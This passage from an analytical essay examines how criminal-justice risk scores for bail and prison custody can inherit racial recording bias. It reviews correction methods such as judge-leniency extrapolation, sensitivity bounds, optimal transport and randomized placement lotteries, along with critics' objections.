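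Overlap remains where overrides change placements and, approximately, among people just either side of a cut-off. Mandatory overrides add little, since they move everyone with a given restriction the same way. Discretionary overrides do provide comparisons, but officials usually make them because they know or suspect something about the person. Overlap therefore shrinks when staff follow the score closely, but when they rely more on their own judgement, unrecorded reasons are more likely to explain any difference in outcomes. A change to the classification form can help. Since New Mexico ended its health override in May 2025, people who would have moved up have been able to stay at lower levels, and researchers could compare them with similar people from before the change.

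Finally, these methods assume that one person's placement does not affect another's conduct. Coston and colleagues thought this reasonable for families reported to a hotline. It is doubtful in Nebraska's prisons, because NCJR found higher rates of violent and serious infractions in units that mixed custody levels. A model might correctly predict how one man would behave in medium custody and still be wrong about what would happen if the prison moved 300 men there.

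### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Arnold and colleagues applied their item-by-item method to bail decisions in New York City, where the outcome is missing for anyone a judge detains. In arraignments from November 2008 to November 2013, judges released 72 per cent of defendants, and 30 per cent of those released later missed court or were rearrested. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges released 85 per cent or more.

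Suppose judges who release 65, 75 and 85 per cent of defendants see misconduct rates of 26, 29 and 32 per cent among the people they release. The misconduct rate rises by 3 points for every 10-point rise in the release rate, so a judge who released everyone would see a rate of about 36.5 per cent. Arnold and colleagues made this kind of extrapolation for the overall misconduct rate and for its relation to race and to each of 12 items, such as earlier convictions. They could then calculate Γ for all defendants, including those whom judges had detained.

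Every item differed between Black and white defendants with the same risk of misconduct, and nearly all of these differences raised Black defendants' scores. A conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than equally risky white defendants. Purging the items removed the gap and cut the model's mean squared error by 12.1 per cent.

Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the two gains came from different steps. Correcting for the missing outcomes cut the error by about 12.5 per cent but hardly changed the racial gap. Purging then removed the gap and made the predictions slightly less accurate. Dobbie, Arnold and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, had already found that both a machine learning model and a simpler regression discriminated against Black defendants, although the training data did not include race.

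The method measures misconduct from court and police records. If police rearrest Black defendants more readily, defendants classed as "equally risky" are only equally likely to have misconduct recorded. Arnold and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend much less on the police, so biased arrests are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A prison could copy the design if it assigned files to classification officers by rota and some officers overrode the score much more often than others. But in a state such as New Mexico, discretionary overrides are too rare for officers to differ much. Estimating what would happen if everyone stayed at the lower level would also mean extrapolating much further than from 85 to 100 per cent. Custody researchers have instead compared people just above and just below a cut-off, as Gwinn and colleagues did in federal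 prisons in 2025. This gives a good estimate of the placement effect near the cut-off, but nobody seems to have used such estimates to correct a custody score.

### How unequal the recording would have to be

Researchers who cannot measure recording bias can still ask how large it would need to be to overturn a finding. In Canada's 2023 reports on its admission scale, for example, Indigenous women had upheld charges more often than other women with the same rating. Researchers could start by assuming that the two groups behave the same and that the whole gap arises because officers charge Indigenous women more readily for each breach.

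If women commit m breaches on average, at random times, and each breach leads to a charge with probability r, the share with at least one charge is 1 − e^(−mr). Among women rated minimum on a new sentence, that share was 44% for Indigenous women and 27% for the others, so mr is −ln(1 − 0.44) = 0.58 for Indigenous women and −ln(1 − 0.27) = 0.31 for the others. If both groups commit the same number of breaches on average, a breach by an Indigenous woman must be nearly twice as likely to lead to a charge.

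| Scale's rating | Indigenous women charged | Other women charged | Ratio of charging needed to explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 44% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Medium | 72% | 52% | 1.7 |

For bias alone to explain the finding, officers would have to charge Indigenous women about 1.8 times as readily. If a few women commit most of the breaches, as is likely, the ratio needed rises above 2. A smaller bias would explain only part of the finding. If officers charged Indigenous women 1.3 times as readily, the women's real rate of breaches in minimum security would still be about 1.4 times as high.

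Recording bias does not have to explain the whole ratio. Staff overrides moved Indigenous women rated minimum to a higher security level more often than others with the same rating, and conditions there could have led to more charges. Longer stays in prison would also give more time for a charge. Suspecting some bias is therefore not enough to overturn the finding, but a moderate recording bias combined with a placement effect might be. The prison service could estimate the recording bias by having reviewers watch a random sample of camera footage and count how many breaches by each group led to a charge.

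Fogliato and colleagues get wider ranges because they allow any pattern of hidden offending. If 12 per cent of white defendants in the Broward County data had reoffended undetected, the AUC of COMPAS for white defendants could be anywhere from .51 (useless) to .84 (very good). If that share were above about 13 per cent in the Pennsylvania sentencing data, the tool built on those data could underestimate white people's risk instead of overestimating it.

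This step is still necessary with new fairness tests. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, examined how long people took to reoffend, not only whether they did. On the COMPAS data, they detected no racial disparity within risk groups over short follow-up periods. Their test compares the score with the record in more detail, but uneven recording could still create or hide a disparity.

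### Training on white people's records

If the records of Black defendants contain more error, designers can train a model without those records. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, did this with 300,000 arraignments from a large US city to predict arrest for a violent crime within 21 months of release. They discarded predictors that people involved in the system might think biased, including postcode, employment, juvenile record and arrests for minor offences, and kept 21. They trained the model on white defendants only and counted a missed violent arrest as eight times as bad as a false alarm.

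The model flagged 28 per cent of white defendants, and 85 per cent of those flags were false alarms, since only 7.5 per cent of white defendants were arrested for violence. Applied unchanged to Black defendants, it flagged 41 per cent, while 11 per cent were arrested. The model could not have learned to treat race differently, because it was trained only on white defendants. The gap arose because the Black defendants in the records were younger on average and had more earlier arrests.

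To remove that gap, the researchers used optimal transport, a way of reshaping one distribution into another while changing the cases as little as possible. With a single item, this amounts to matching ranks. If five Black men have 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 earlier arrests and five white men have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, the method changes the 9 to 6 and the 5 to 3. With 21 items, it adjusts all the values in a record together. In the researchers' illustration, an 18-year-old Black man with three earlier robbery arrests might receive the values of a 20-year-old white man with one.

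Berk and colleagues reported the results as prediction sets, which are lists of outcomes built to contain the true one at least 95 per cent of the time. When a prediction is too uncertain to narrow to one outcome, the set contains both.

| Prediction | White defendants | Black defendants, transported | Black defendants, as for new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violent arrest | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| Violent arrest | 3% | 3% | 3% |
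| Could be either | 39% | 39% | 43% |

The last column uses an approximation for people outside the original calculation, which the researchers restricted to 4,000 Black defendants because of limited computer memory. The forecasts for the two groups are nearly the same, but the method was designed to make them so, so their similarity does not show that the forecasts are right.

The main objection to the method is that it treats white people's records as the right standard, though they have errors too. Fogliato and colleagues assumed the opposite, that white people's records are the ones with offences missing. If police overlook some white offending, a model trained on white defendants will underestimate risk for everyone. If part of the difference between 7.5 and 11 per cent is real, the method removes that part along with the bias. For bias to account for the whole difference, police would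 have to arrest Black defendants for violence about one and a half times as readily as white defendants.

An earlier version, *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (Berk and Kuchibhotla, 2021), adjusted the records by weighting. Its probability guarantees held only if Black and white defendants with the same record were equally likely to be arrested afterwards, an assumption Berk and Kuchibhotla called implausible. They accepted that their forecasts might underestimate Black defendants' risk of arrest and described the results as forecasts for a fair world.

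That answer is more persuasive for bail than for custody. Prison staff need to know what will happen on the wing, and underestimating risk would harm the people who live there. Berk and colleagues also argue that nobody loses, because white defendants' scores do not change. But prison officials often set cut-offs to fill a planned number of beds at each custody level. If fewer Black men reached the cut-off for close custody, an agency that wanted those beds full would lower it, and some white men would move into close custody.

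Both purging and transport use race explicitly, which raises legal problems in the United States. Arnold and colleagues explain that a conventional instrument may face a disparate-impact claim because it gives different scores to groups with the same risk, while a corrected one may face a disparate-treatment claim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, note that the Supreme Court treats unequal impact as relevant to equal protection but not sufficient to prove discrimination. The pressure to correct scores has also weakened. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate*, President Trump announced in April 2025 that his administration would end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In Canada, by contrast, Ontario already reviews some Indigenous prisoners' scores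 differently.

### Revalidation and a standing lottery

An instrument can become less accurate as the prison population, the rules and the staff change. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail, argues for continuous monitoring, partly because tools often predict less well in a new setting than they did at first. Regular revalidation would catch this decline, but on its own it would not detect inherited bias, because each new test uses records that the same institution made.

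Random assignment provides information that routine records cannot, and a trial in California showed that a prison system can carry it out. According to Berk's account, state law let the department run pilot studies on up to 10 per cent of its prisoners. Staff told each new arrival about the random assignment, and nobody formally complained, though Berk notes that prisoners had little choice but to cooperate. The extra cost per person was low because the department already collected most of the data. The project took more than seven years, about half of it spent on preliminary studies that built trust between the researchers and the department.

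Randomising the form also created overlap, meaning that men with the same record could be placed at different levels. A single, strictly applied score rules this out. Of the men placed in Level III under the new form, 47 per cent would have gone to a different level under the old one. Of those placed in Level I under the old form, 32 per cent would have gone to a different level under the new one. In total, about 2,000 men had a level that depended on which form they were given.

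The new form also seemed to rank people better. Among men at the same level, those who scored 20 points higher had 5.6 times the odds of misconduct on the new form and 3.2 times the odds on the old. This comparison is rough because a point may not mean the same thing on both forms. Neither result was broken down by race.

A permanent version could be much smaller. Each year, a computer could randomly assign half of the people who score just above a cut-off to the lower level, so nobody would be held more strictly than their score indicated. If misconduct rates were 30 per cent at one level and 40 per cent at the other, about 350 people at each level would usually be enough to detect the difference, or 1,400 in all to test two racial groups separately. A state with few people near the cut-off could combine several years of data.

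The lottery would let an agency see how people near the cutoff behave at the lower level, whatever staff think of them. It would not show how someone far above the cutoff would behave there, and officers would still write the reports on behavior. Losing the lottery would also have consequences. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2019), which advises California's legislature, pointed out that placement can affect a person's ability to earn credits towards earlier release. Without a lottery, though, everyone who would have entered it would stay at the higher level.

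### The case that no adjustment can recover a clean signal

Critics of risk assessment doubt that these methods can work. *Fairness Deconstructed* (2021) argues that AI pretrial risk tools reinforce discrimination, although their supporters see them as a way to make treatment more equal. Technical researchers accept much of the critics' premise. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to directly estimate the true risk of offending. Berk and colleagues prove that, for every fairness measure that uses outcomes, isolating the algorithm's fairness requires untestable causal assumptions.

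The objection to the methods above is that each relies on something the institution produced. Changing the outcome the instrument predicts means relying on the injury log and on the officer who names the attacker. Dropping an item requires an assumption about unrecorded conduct. Comparing judges takes the arrest record as given, and training on white defendants takes their arrests as the standard. If police, courts and prisons all treat a group more severely, an adjustment at one stage will rely on a record that was biased at another.

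A stronger version of this argument can be made about prisons. Refusing work or answering back is an offence only because the prison has made it one, and officers let much of it pass. It may make little sense to speak of a person's true rate of insolence apart from what officers choose to treat as insolence. Predicting conduct under a fixed custody level similarly gives up the idea of a single risk for each person, since it estimates a different risk for each place the person might live. On this view, a corrected score could be worse than an uncorrected one, because a prisoner would find it harder to challenge.

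Defenders of scoring can reply that staff who decide without a score use the same records and give them weights that nobody can inspect. They can also point out that some conclusions hold even if the records are biased, such as the finding that the federal tool PATTERN overpredicts general reoffending by Black men. Assigning placements by lottery would likewise measure the effect of placement on injuries whether or not minor reports are fair. So researchers can learn something despite the bias, but an agency still would not know the right score for a particular man, and critics can fairly say that prisons have to place him anyway.

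Both Berk and colleagues and their critics accept that a risk algorithm cannot repair unequal policing. Berk's group argues that blaming the algorithm distracts from reforming the police and courts, while the critics conclude that the score lends authority to the inequality. In practice, they disagree about whether the alternative to scoring is unchecked staff discretion or fewer people in high custody.

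Whether an act counts as insolence depends largely on the officer, whereas a serious injury such as a broken jaw can be established whatever officers think of the people involved. A prison could therefore set custody levels by the risk of serious injury alone and deal with insolence through ordinary discipline. It would have to accept that most of the people it flagged would not cause such an injury, and decide how much stricter their conditions should be on that evidence.
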